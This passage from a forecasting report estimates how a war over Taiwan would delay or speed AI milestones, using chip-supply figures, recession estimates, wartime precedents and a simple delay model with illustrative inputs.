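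A war that stopped both countries from adding chips would lengthen the American lead, measured in months, even though the ratio of their compute stayed the same. Seven times as much compute is 0.85 factors of ten. On the earlier estimates, effective compute grows by about 1.1 factors of ten a year in peacetime, so a country with a seventh of the leader's chips is about nine months behind. If neither country could add chips and better methods still contributed 0.5 factors of ten a year, the same gap would take 20 months to make up.

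This assumes that the two countries have equally good methods and that each gives its leading developer the same share of its chips. But Chinese developers have stayed closer to American ones than you would expect from their chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, although the United States owned far more AI chips, and better ones. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick estimated the lag at a few months.

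China could also concentrate its chips in one project. At the end of 2025, xAI, a leading American laboratory, had roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. A Chinese project with every AI chip in the country might have had about three times as much. Those chips would be spread across many data centres, which makes it harder to train one model on all of them. Huawei's centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the estimated capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American government could respond by merging American laboratories.

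A narrow gap might bring the milestone forward by making both sides hurry. Yadav and Reason expected a higher risk of accidents if China seemed competitive and Western countries tried to outpace it. A developer trying to stay ahead may reach the milestone sooner by cutting short safety tests that it would have time to finish if it had a two-year lead.

### Who has the chips now

Estimates of China's share differ because they count different chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by then. The median estimate, 660,000, would add about 3 per cent of the world's stock to China's total.

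Epoch AI also estimates, from customs records and domestic production figures, that about 10 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to China, including chips China made itself, and 72 per cent went to the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share higher, at roughly an eighth of the world total, or 2.8 million H100 equivalents (with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million). That figure includes capacity that Chinese companies rent from foreign cloud providers. In a war, sanctions could end those rentals almost at once, while chips inside China would keep running.

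If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold in 2026, it will reach about 52 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2027. If it is divided according to the shares in the customs data, the United States would have about 37 million and China about 5 million. China's figure is probably too high, because the country is getting much less than a tenth of the chips made in 2026.

### What China can make for itself

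According to Epoch AI, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's, mostly because each one is much weaker.

The small number of chips is not due to a lack of processor factories. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's largest foundry, at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The lower figure is 720,000 a year, while the four largest American chip designers used about 400,000 wafers in 2025. SMIC's wafers yield less computing power, however. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. American export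 controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese-made ones will arrive before 2030.

Memory is the tighter limit for now. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) also names memory and lithography equipment as the hard bottlenecks. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates for Huawei's production in 2026, and a judgement of how a war would affect each source of memory.

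| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | In a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, probably Chinese | Would probably continue |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | Would probably continue |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | Would mostly stop |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | Would stop once the stockpile ran out |

Both versions of the 950 have about half the computing power of an H100. The 990,000 that do not need foreign memory therefore provide about half a million H100 equivalents, or a little over half of Huawei's output in 2026. Their slower memory makes most of them poorly suited to some kinds of work, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's.

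China's memory makers are expanding quickly. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could reach about a million H100 equivalents a year by 2028, about 1 per cent of what Nvidia would make in peacetime. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output could reach 12 to 18 million in 2030 on very optimistic assumptions about memory. A war would make that harder if foreign companies stopped selling and servicing the equipment that Chinese factories still use.

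### American chips in China

China has recently imported almost no American chips legally, so a war would take away little that it now gets. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for sale there. A rule followed in January, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that it could allow exports of up to a million chips. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so a million of them would provide more processing power than Huawei's whole output for 2026.

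China then blocked them. Its customs agents received orders in January to stop H200 imports, according to the newsletter AI Central, and the American commerce secretary confirmed in April that Nvidia had made no money from selling the chip in China. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still described successful shipments as highly uncertain. TrendForce expected domestic products to take nearly 90 per cent of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026.

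That 90 per cent overstates China's independence, because a chip can count as domestic and still contain foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. IFP, an American think tank, says TSMC has made more than three million advanced processor dies (the pieces of silicon inside a finished chip) directly for Chinese firms' AI efforts, sometimes in breach of American rules. A war would end any such supply, and probably most smuggling, which may account for a third of the AI compute in China.

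### Which country would lose more?

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think a war before 2030 could let China catch up with the United States or overtake it, because they doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry by then. The AI Futures Project's case for American confidence is that compute decides the race and that TSMC is within the American sphere of influence, because it relies on equipment from the United States and its allies. That case looks weaker if war stops the fabs, since influence over TSMC would then bring the United States little new compute.

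But *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that China would lose Taiwanese and American chips too. It suggests that the balance would depend on how quickly each country increases production at home.

Judging by the figures, the United States would probably stay ahead, at least until about 2030. China would keep a larger share of its supply, but from a much smaller base. Huawei might keep over half of its output, which is about half a million H100 equivalents a year. The West might have almost no supply before 2028 and about 15 per cent of pre-war output from then on, but that 15 per cent is about 8 million H100 equivalents a year.

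Even if the United States produced no chips, China would need a long time to catch up. If China made 2 million H100 equivalents a year, twice the estimate for Huawei in 2028 to allow for other Chinese companies, and started 32 million behind, it would need 16 years if no chips wore out. If a fifth of each country's stock retired every year, it would catch up after about seven years, because the larger stock would lose more chips.

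China could start to catch up around 2030 if its production reached the optimistic 12 to 18 million a year while American production was still stuck at 8 million. It would then gain 4 to 10 million a year on the United States, but would have a gap of more than 30 million to close. The United States would also be opening new fabs by then if it had started to rebuild in 2027. China is therefore unlikely to lead in compute at a milestone that forecasters expect before 2030, unless the war also destroyed American data centres. For a milestone in the mid-2030s, the pace of rebuilding matters more than how much compute each country had when the war began.

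This comparison covers AI chips only. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of semiconductors, but that estimate covers chips of all kinds and their use throughout the economy. It suggests that China would have a deeper recession, which might leave less money for AI. It does not measure how much AI compute either country would lose.

### Could Taiwan keep its fabs out of Chinese hands?

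In their 2023 report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason considered four ways Taiwan might protect its chip industry or deny it to an invader.

Taiwan could destroy the fabs, or threaten to. Yadav and Reason doubted that the threat would deter China, because it wants the island mainly for political reasons. They also doubted that Taiwan would carry out the threat, since doing so would ruin a large part of its economy and might damage public morale. The United States would also have less reason to fight for the island if the fabs were gone.

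They considered it more credible that Taiwan would disable key equipment, but only as a last resort. Acting early would harm Taiwan in a war it might still win, but if it waited too long, Chinese forces might prevent it. The government might not get to choose, because engineers inside the fabs could act on their own.

Another option was to evacuate the engineers whose knowledge China could not replace, probably to Japan or South Korea. TSMC had about 73,000 employees, so the organisers would have to identify a small group and get them out while Taiwan was still resisting. Yadav and Reason thought this unlikely. They added that some evacuees might never return, which would slow recovery even if Taiwan won.

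The last option was indirect protection, which meant using sanctions and international law to deter an invasion and so keep the fabs safe. They expected many countries to impose sanctions but doubted that those countries could sustain them against an economy as large as China's. They did not expect international law to stop an invasion.

The effect on AI timelines would depend on whether Taiwan's fabs were destroyed or only disabled. Destroyed fabs would take years to replace. If Taiwan only disabled its equipment and then won the war, foreign suppliers could help repair it, and the shortage might be much shorter.

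### What would captured fabs be worth?

If Taiwan did none of these things, China might take the fabs intact. But as Breckenfeld argued, they would be worth little without willing engineers, and ASML would probably stop sending people and parts. Yadav and Reason accept much of this. They point out that the machines need constant attention from skilled technicians, and they doubt that an occupied TSMC could stay at the leading edge indefinitely, but they note that specialists from SMIC might replace some of the missing staff.

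Memory is another obstacle, which the 2023 report does not discuss. Captured fabs would give China better processors, but in 2026 Huawei does not have enough memory to go with them. Epoch AI's figures imply a rough upper limit on what the fabs could add. In 2026 Nvidia's chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's. If China used captured fabs to make processors as good as Nvidia's but had only its own high-bandwidth memory, it could therefore get at most 2.7 times as much computing power from that memory. By 2028 the ratio is about nine, so production of a million H100 equivalents a year could rise to at most about 9 million.

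That would be slightly more than the 8 million a year that American plants might supply at that stage. China would need nearly everything to go right, including chip designs as good as Nvidia's, working packaging lines and enough spare parts. It might get extra memory from Micron's Taiwanese plants or from stocks at the packaging factories, but running a captured memory plant would pose the same problems as running a captured fab.

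Captured fabs would therefore be of little use to China in the first year or two. They could matter more by 2028 or later, especially if sanctions weakened and foreign suppliers came back. Even partial production would be significant for China because its own output is so low. Keeping just a twentieth of Taiwan's pre-war AI chip production going would give it about 2.6 million H100 equivalents a year, three times what Huawei makes in 2026.

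### Chips in exchange for peace

China might gain more from a settlement than from a conquest, because the fabs would keep their engineers and suppliers. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests that the United States and China could trade looser export controls or chipmaking technology for peace before any large-scale fighting.

The United States and China have already linked chips to other disputes. After China restricted exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, the American commerce secretary said that the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to get those shipments moving again, according to SemiAnalysis. A blockade of Taiwan would give China a much stronger bargaining position than its control of magnets did, although American leaders might also be less willing to make concessions under military pressure.

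The effect on AI would depend on what China asked for. If it obtained a tenth of the AI chips made in Taiwan, it would get about 5 million H100 equivalents a year at the production rate expected for the start of 2027, enough to double its stock in the first year. China would have nearly twice as much compute as it would with its own production alone, which would bring it about three months closer to the United States.

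By the same arithmetic, American developers with a tenth less compute would reach the milestone only about two weeks late. A forecast of when anyone first reaches it would barely change, although the race would be closer.

China's refusal of the H200 suggests that it might prefer equipment to finished chips. Advanced lithography machines would remove a limit that otherwise lasts until at least 2030. SMIC would need years to install them and learn to use them well, so they would have little effect on a milestone in 2029 but might have a large effect on one in 2035. Finished chips would help within months, and the United States could stop the deliveries later.

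## What else would a war change about AI development?

A war could also cause a recession that cuts investment in AI, lead governments to take over AI laboratories, and bring attacks on data centres. Most of these effects look smaller than the chip shortage, and the evidence for them is weaker. The exception is a large nuclear war, which could destroy the AI industry.

### Would AI investment survive a recession?

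Economists expect a war over Taiwan to cause a very deep recession. The table shows Bloomberg Economics estimates that Insurance Journal published in February 2026, and a later version from *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026). The Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, gives its own figures on its website, Vision of Humanity.

| Source | Conflict | Loss of world output in first year | Loss of US output |
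|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of Humanity | Blockade | 2.8% ($2.7 trillion) | Not given |
| Insurance Journal | Year-long blockade | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| Vision of Humanity | Full-scale conflict | $10 trillion | Not given |
| Insurance Journal | War between the US and China | 9.6% ($10.6 trillion) | 6.6% |
| Leonard | War between the US and China | More than 8% | About 7% |

The two sets of estimates are similar for a war but not for a blockade. The institute expects China and Taiwan to bear $1.6 trillion of the $2.7 trillion. Bloomberg Economics spreads the damage more widely because it assumes that every industry using chips shrinks in line with the chip supply. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's figure of about 5 per cent for a blockade.

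The chip shortage causes much of this recession, partly because AI companies would spend less when there were fewer chips to buy. A forecaster who adds separate delays for the shortage and the recession may therefore count some of the damage twice. Suppose investors cut spending on AI by half and the chip supply fell to 15 per cent of its pre-war level, the share estimated earlier for 2028. Companies would still have more than three times as much money for each available chip as before the war, so the shortage would limit them much more than the recession would.

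The recession would matter more after a blockade that left the fabs intact, because chips would then be for sale again and companies might not be able to afford them. If companies bought half as many chips as planned for one year, the world's stock of AI compute would grow 1.8-fold that year instead of 2.6-fold. AI development would be delayed by about two months if growth then returned to its old rate. If companies instead kept their yearly chip purchases at the pre-crisis level for two years, while chips kept improving 1.35-fold a year, the delay would be about five months. Both estimates assume that algorithms keep improving about 3.2-fold a year.

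A financial crash could do more damage than this. TSMC's ten largest customers were worth a combined $14 trillion when Bloomberg Economics made its February estimates, and it warns that a market crash and a slump in investment could add to the American losses. The China specialist Victor Shih, quoted in The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*, expects American chip companies that rely on Taiwan to lose their cash flow immediately and AI companies to have trouble serving their customers. His prediction about AI companies is less convincing, since the chips already in data centres would keep working and their owners could charge more for their use.

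A shortage of money would do the most harm at the start of rebuilding. The five or six fabs that could replace AI's share of Taiwan's output might cost $210 billion, and investors might hesitate to pay for them during a crash. If that delayed construction by a year, compute would barely grow for an extra year, which would delay AI by roughly another six to nine months. Governments would have strong reasons to pay for the fabs instead.

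A recession would therefore probably set AI back by a few months, or by most of a year if it delayed the new fabs. The estimates of economic losses come from detailed models, but no recession has occurred with AI investment near its present size, so how that investment would respond is mostly a guess.

### What could a government do with the chips that are left?

Governments would probably influence who got the remaining chips. Leonard describes an exercise in which European officials considered what would happen if Taiwan's chip exports fell by half. They were confident that their economies would cope, until delegates representing Taipei and Washington told them that the United States would get all the remaining chips, because Taiwan depends on it for military support. If American buyers normally get 72 per cent of new AI compute, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, getting all of a halved supply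 would leave them with 69 per cent of their usual amount and buyers elsewhere with none.

A government could also merge the laboratories. On the earlier calculation, pooling their compute would save about four months. Researchers could also combine methods that each laboratory had kept secret, which would save about two more months if it made training 1.5 times as efficient. But the laboratories have built their software for different kinds of chips, in separate data centres, and the merged staff would need time to make it work together. They could run separate experiments on the pooled chips long before they could train one model on all of them.

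Requisition could provide more compute than a merger, because cloud companies and other businesses own most AI chips. If a government raised one laboratory's share of the world's AI compute from 5% to 20%, the fourfold increase would save about seven months. Requisition would also take compute away from paying customers just as the economy was shrinking, so it would make most sense if leaders believed that AI could decide the war.

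Requisition, like the merger in the 2025 simulation, counts as an effect of the war only to the extent that the war makes it more likely.

Secrecy would probably slow progress. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes a secret wartime project. Researchers on such a project could not publish or talk freely to colleagues elsewhere, and security rules might exclude many foreign staff. If secrecy slowed algorithmic progress by a fifth during a three-year pause in which that progress was already at half speed, the milestone would arrive nearly two months later. The figure of a fifth is invented, and nobody has measured how much secrecy would slow a modern AI laboratory.

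### How much did wartime research achieve in the 1940s?

The best-known precedent is the Manhattan Project, which began in 1942 and tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. Because the government cared more about speed than cost, the project could build plants to try several ways of making bomb material before anyone knew which would work best. Wartime programmes also brought better radar into service within a few years and turned penicillin into a mass-produced drug.

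Other work had to wait. American companies stopped making civilian cars in February 1942, and many scientists left basic research for weapons work. Vannevar Bush, who ran the main wartime research agency, reported in 1945 that most of the war's research had applied existing knowledge. He worried about a shortage of scientists because the war had kept young people from training. But the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that places where the agency had paid for more research went on producing more inventions until at least the 1970s.

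Unlike these cases, AI already gets a lot of money. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or around $30 billion at today's prices. Companies now spend roughly thirty times that on AI chips and data centres every year. The atomic scientists had small budgets before the project, so government money could speed up their work enormously. AI researchers are short of chips, and in a war over Taiwan more money would not quickly produce more of them.

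When the Manhattan Project faced a shortage of copper for its electromagnets, it borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury. This worked because the Treasury already had the silver in a vault. The nearest equivalent for AI would be requisitioning chips from commercial data centres, which would help one project without adding to the world's supply.

Rubber is a closer parallel to the loss of Taiwan. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut the United States off from about nine tenths of its natural rubber. The government paid for factories to make synthetic rubber, and by 1944 they supplied most of the rubber the country used. But chemists already knew how to make it and American companies could build the equipment, whereas new fabs would depend on ASML's machines and on engineers who take years to train. Even if money is available, replacing Taiwan's output would take an estimated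 four to six years, as discussed earlier, which is about twice as long as the rubber programme took.

### Attacks on data centres

During a war, AI would depend mainly on the chips already in data centres, which makes data centres an obvious target. Recent wars have shown how vulnerable they are. Stokel-Walker's article *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (Scientific American, in Ukrainian translation) quotes a prediction that drone strikes that destroy data centres will first become commonplace in 2026.

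The first reports after an attack on data centres can be far too optimistic about how long repairs will take. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. That week, WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) called the disruption local and limited, and AWS said repairs in the Emirates were progressing. But a second group of data centres in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. According to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), AWS admitted in September that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three zones in the Emirates. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

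The attacks in Russia did more damage to AI. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the technology company Yandex within four days, and then one owned by the bank Sberbank and another serving the social network VKontakte. One of the Yandex sites, in Kaluga, is the largest data centre in Russia, with a capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Mint's *Decoded* reports that the three sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which use Nvidia processors that sanctions would make hard to replace.

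Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) reports that most experts expect repairs to Yandex's data centres to take months, if not years. The claim in the title comes from the head of an activist group, and Mint considers the long-term effect on Russian AI uncertain. Russia was not close to leading in AI, so we can learn little from the strikes about when anyone will first reach a milestone. But they show that an attacker can disable several of a company's main sites in a few days. Yandex had practised for losing one of its six data centres, but not for losing three.

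Spare capacity elsewhere can greatly reduce the damage from an attack on a data centre. When a Russian attack destroyed a Kyiv data centre of the hosting company MiroHost in September, only about one customer in twenty was affected, because the company had reserved computers in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. An AI laboratory could similarly protect its models and methods by keeping copies at other sites, but it could not easily protect its computing power, because during a chip shortage it would have no spare processors to move to. A government that gathered its best chips at a few large sites would speed up training but make a successful attack more damaging.

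American data centres would be much harder for China to reach than the Gulf sites were for Iran. A missile strike on the American mainland would also risk a far larger war, so sabotage and cyberattacks seem more likely. A cyberattack might shut down a site for weeks without destroying its chips, and most laboratories could recover from that fairly quickly. The forum post on war timelines also mentions assassinations, which would deprive a country of knowledge it could not back up.

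Attacks on the surviving fabs would have less effect at first. With 15 per cent of the old supply, the compute stock would grow by only about 10 per cent a year, so losing that growth would set developers back by about half a month of normal progress for each year the fabs were shut. The greater harm would come later, because Arizona's fabs and engineers would be the starting point for rebuilding the industry.

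Operators could still make data centres safer. Stokel-Walker describes barriers around generators and ventilation equipment, screens that block aerial surveillance, and sensors that detect approaching drones. Current security standards mostly concern intruders. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* also argues that governments and companies can reduce the danger. If they did so before a war over Taiwan, the expected damage would be less than that seen in Russia and the Gulf.

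### Could military research outrun the shortage?

The strongest argument that a war could bring advanced AI sooner is that governments would treat AI as a weapon and spend whatever it took. In the Manifold market discussed earlier, traders gave this about one chance in five. The usual reply is that more money won't help if nobody is making the chips. Chatham House makes a similar point about chips in general, saying that companies cannot easily stockpile them or switch suppliers. The reply is right about new chips, but a government can also move existing chips to a single project, which would matter more during a pause.

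Effective compute grows by about 1.1 factors of ten a year in peacetime, but by only 0.25 in a pause with algorithmic progress at half speed. Quadrupling a project's compute adds 0.6 factors of ten, which equals seven months of peacetime progress or 29 months of progress in a pause. Losing chips in an attack also delays a project more in a pause. The table compares each change with the same war without that change, assuming that the change happens at once and its effect lasts. A milestone cannot arrive before the change itself, so a project less than 29 months from a milestone would gain only the time it had left.

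| Change | If the milestone comes after the pause | If it comes during the pause | Evidence for the size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories merge (2.5 times the compute) | 4 months earlier | Up to 19 months earlier | An assumption in a simulation |
| Government requisitions chips (4 times the compute) | 7 months earlier | Up to 29 months earlier | An invented figure |
| Attack destroys a tenth of the leader's compute | Half a month later | 2 months later | Attacks on ordinary data centres |
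| Attack destroys half of the leader's compute | 3 months later | 14 months later | No comparable attack on an AI leader |

By these figures, a project whose compute quadrupled on the first day of the war would reach the milestone sooner than in peacetime, as the optimists expect, only if the milestone was less than about eight and a half months away when the war began. If the merger were the only gain, the limit would be under six months. Both limits would be shorter in practice because moving the chips would take time.

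For a milestone further away, algorithmic progress would have to run at 2.2 times its old rate throughout the pause, as calculated earlier. More money could pay for more researchers, but they might have to wait for chips too. A government could order Intel to make AI chips instead of processors for personal computers, but the redesign would take years.

A war might also draw the best engineers into military projects that don't advance frontier AI. A commenter on the forum post predicted that AI would soon let drones recognise targets by themselves, without a cable to an operator. Armies might well pay for this during a war, and it could win battles. But it needs small models that run on cheap hardware, and work on them would contribute little to an automated coder or AGI.

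The fighting might also end before a large AI programme produced results. Bloomberg Economics considers a war of a few months plausible, although it models a full year to make its scenarios comparable. The Manhattan Project took about three years. Governments could keep spending on AI after a ceasefire, as the United States kept spending on nuclear weapons after 1945, and new fabs might be opening by then. A war could therefore speed up AI progress in the years after it without making up for the time lost during it.

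### If the war goes nuclear

All these estimates assume that an industry able to build AI would survive the war. Bloomberg Economics assumes that neither the United States nor China strikes the other's homeland or uses nuclear weapons, but warns that a real war would carry significant risks of both. The forum post leaves open whether the United States could bomb the Chinese mainland without causing a nuclear war. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but the post questions whether anyone can be sure the promise would survive a war.

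Nuclear weapons could also help cause the war. One commenter on the post points out that Taiwan had a secret nuclear programme until the late 1980s and might be able to revive it. Another replies that trying to revive it would make war highly probable, and that a few simple bombs would not save Taiwan from defeat.

A limited use of nuclear weapons, against ships for example, might leave the world's data centres and most of its fabs intact. A forecaster could treat it as a severe version of the wars already described, with a worse financial crash and more government control. But a large nuclear exchange against cities could destroy power grids, universities and the trade that chipmaking depends on, and past trends in AI would no longer be useful for forecasting its progress.

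If a war over Taiwan turned nuclear, there would be no sensible way to estimate the delay to AI in years. Suppose that 95 out of 100 possible wars delay an AI milestone by two years, and that the other five involve a nuclear exchange that makes it impossible to say when or whether AI will reach it. The median delay is still two years, but the average can't be calculated. Assuming a 50-year delay for those five wars would give an average of 4.4 years, and assuming 200 years would give 11.9, so the average would depend mostly on an arbitrary number.

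## What would a forecast conditioned on war have to contain?

A forecast of AI during a war has to connect eight things: the date and type of conflict, the surviving share of chip output, the length of the pause, the compute stock in each country, how chips are divided between training and use, algorithmic progress, how governments respond, and the date of the milestone. Nobody has published a forecast that covers them all. Even a small version with invented inputs shows which ones matter most. Forecasters could collect many of the missing judgements before any war begins.

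### The chain from war to milestone

A forecast has to specify the type of conflict first, because most other inputs depend on it. A blockade that leaves the fabs intact and an invasion that destroys them imply different surviving shares, different pauses and probably different reactions in Washington. Choosing each input independently could produce impossible scenarios, such as one where Taiwan's fabs are in ruins but deliveries return to normal in six months.

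The pause doesn't need a guess of its own. Once the forecaster has a surviving share for each month, the stock-and-flow formula gives the date when deliveries again exceed the chips that wear out. For a single developer, the rest of the chain fits into one equation:

E(t) = log₁₀[K(t) × m(t) × u(t)] + A(t)

E is the developer's effective compute, measured in factors of ten. K is the compute stock of the developer's country, m is the share of that stock the developer controls, and u is the fraction of that share used for training. A is the accumulated gain from better methods, also measured in factors of ten. It grows more slowly when researchers have fewer chips for experiments. The milestone arrives when any developer in any country reaches the required E.

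A war can change every term. Lost deliveries and attacks on data centres lower K, a merger or requisition raises m, taking chips from customers raises u, and secrecy slows the growth of A. To estimate the war's causal effect, the forecaster runs each simulated world with and without the war, keeping the pace of AI progress before it the same in both runs. For the conditional forecast, they keep only the runs with a war and draw more of them from the kinds of world where war is more likely. The forecaster also needs to estimate the probability of a large nuclear exchange, but doesn't need to give a date for AI milestones in those worlds.

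Researchers have built linked forecasts of this kind for nuclear risk. PAX sapiens' *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026) maps paths to nuclear conflict through 2030 and puts the overall risk at 1.3 per cent. In its forecasts, American nuclear deployments in the region raise the likelihood of nuclear use from 1.1 to 3.4 per cent. If the 1.1 per cent figure assumes no deployments, the three figures imply roughly a 9 per cent chance of deployments, which readers can compare with their own estimates. PAX sapiens calls the deployments a "risk amplifier", but they would also suggest that a crisis was already serious, so they may not cause all of the increase.

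Whitfill and colleagues have already built one part of the chain, an online calculator that converts any path of compute into a path for METR's time horizon. A user could enter a wartime path. But their model ties the time horizon's growth rate to that of compute with no lag, so if compute stays flat, the time horizon should too, as if methods stopped improving during a pause. They ignore the lag because it lasts only months while compute is growing fast. It would last for years in a complete pause, according to the earlier straight-line calculation.

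### What is known about each link

The 2025 simulation *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* is the calculation that covers most of the chain, but it assigns no probabilities to the invasions it models and cuts only one country's supply.

| Link | Input needed | Best available evidence | In an existing forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and type of conflict | Yearly chance of each level of conflict | Forecasting platforms: about 5% a year for an invasion, 12% for a blockade | Partly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use one chance for any severe war |
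| Surviving share | Fraction of AI chip output left each month | Plant schedules: almost none outside China at first, about 15% from 2028 if Taiwan's fabs are lost | Partly. The 2025 simulation cuts American supply only |
| Length of the pause | Time until the stock grows again | Repairs after past accidents, and construction times for new fabs | No |
| Compute stock by country | Working chips in each country | Epoch AI's figures for ownership and customs records | Partly. The 2025 simulation has one company per country |
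| Training and use | Leading developer's split between training, experiments and customers | One estimate for OpenAI in 2024 | Not with a war. The AI Futures model divides chips between training and experiments in peacetime |
| Algorithmic progress | Its rate when compute stops growing | Indirect estimates, about 0.3 to 0.6 of the old rate | Partly. The 2025 simulation assumes a rule |
| State response | Mergers, requisition, secrecy and attacks | Precedents from the 1940s and the 2026 attacks on data centres | Partly. The 2025 simulation includes a merger and a theft |
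| Milestone date | Effective compute still needed | The AI Futures model | Partly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast only whether AGI arrives by 2043 |

The evidence is best for the compute stock at the start of a war, which researchers can count, and worst for the state response, which includes Taiwan's decisions. A commenter on *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* complained that discussions of a war tend to ignore what Taiwan might do, and pointed to its cruise missiles. For AI, Taiwan's most important decision is probably whether to disable its own fabs.

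### A small version with invented inputs

Suppose developers still need to increase effective compute by three factors of ten when a war begins. Compute normally adds 0.6 factors of ten a year (c) and better methods add 0.5 (a), so without the war they would reach the milestone in 3 / 1.1, or about 2.7 years. The war causes a pause of half a year, two years or five years, corresponding roughly to a short blockade, a year-long blockade and the loss of Taiwan's fabs. All the inputs, including the weights in the table, are illustrative.

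Five years is long for a complete pause, but the figure also accounts for the slow growth that could follow a shorter one. In the earlier case, a one-year pause followed by three years of 10 per cent growth loses as much compute as a complete pause of about 3.8 years, so the five-year case is pessimistic but not extreme.

The delay formula gives these results, in years, where f is the fraction of its old rate at which algorithmic progress continues during the pause:

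| Pause | Weight | Delay at f = 0 | Delay at f = 0.5 | Delay at f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 50% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 years | 30% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 20% | 5.0 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Weighted mean | | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

If the chance that war comes before the milestone is 20 per cent, the 1.4-year delay in the middle column adds only 0.2 × 1.4, or about 0.3 years, to the overall forecast. A forecaster whose average date for the milestone was the middle of 2030 would change it to autumn 2030.

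### The long tail behind a small average

The average delay across 100 worlds is about 0.3 years, but few of them would be late by about that much. Eighty have no war before the milestone and no delay. Ten are delayed by about five months, six by a year and a half, and four by nearly four years. Those four account for more than half of the average. The median delay is zero, so a forecaster who publishes only a median could take the war into account and hardly change the date.

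The small chance of a long delay matters most to people whose plans depend on AI arriving late. In this example, AI would certainly reach the milestone within three years if there were no risk of war, but with that risk included, there is a 4 per cent chance that it takes more than six and a half years.

Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found a similar pattern before the American invasion of Iraq. In *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* (2003), they used option prices to estimate how investors expected a war to affect share prices. The average effect was large, but it combined a 70 per cent chance of a fall of up to 15 per cent, a 20 per cent chance of a fall of 15 to 30 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of something worse. Option prices can show this spread because some options pay only after a large fall. Nobody trades such contracts on the date of advanced AI, so forecasters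 would have to state the whole distribution themselves.

### A war just before the milestone

The delay also depends on how much work developers have left. With algorithmic progress at half speed, that work takes 4.4 times as long during a pause as in peacetime. If little remains, developers finish before the pause ends, so a longer pause would not delay them further. The table keeps the same three pauses and weights, with f = 0.5.

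| Time left without a war | Mean delay | Delay in the five-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 1 year | 1.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 6 months | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 3 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 1 month | 3 months | 3 months |

The last two rows probably overstate the delay, because they leave out the installation backlog and any pooling of laboratories' chips. A milestone that was three months away might arrive on time or even early. But if methods stopped improving altogether and new chips stopped arriving, even a milestone one month away would have to wait for the pause to end.

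If the war is equally likely to begin at any point in the 2.7 years before the milestone, the mean delay falls from 1.4 to about 1.2 years. It falls further if fear of an imminent breakthrough starts the war.

### Which input matters most?

The next table varies one input at a time. Unless otherwise stated, f = 0.5 and the war again begins with three factors of ten still to go. The last column shows the effect on the overall forecast, which is 3.4 months in the original example.

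| Input | Range | Mean delay if there is a war (years) | Change in overall mean (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
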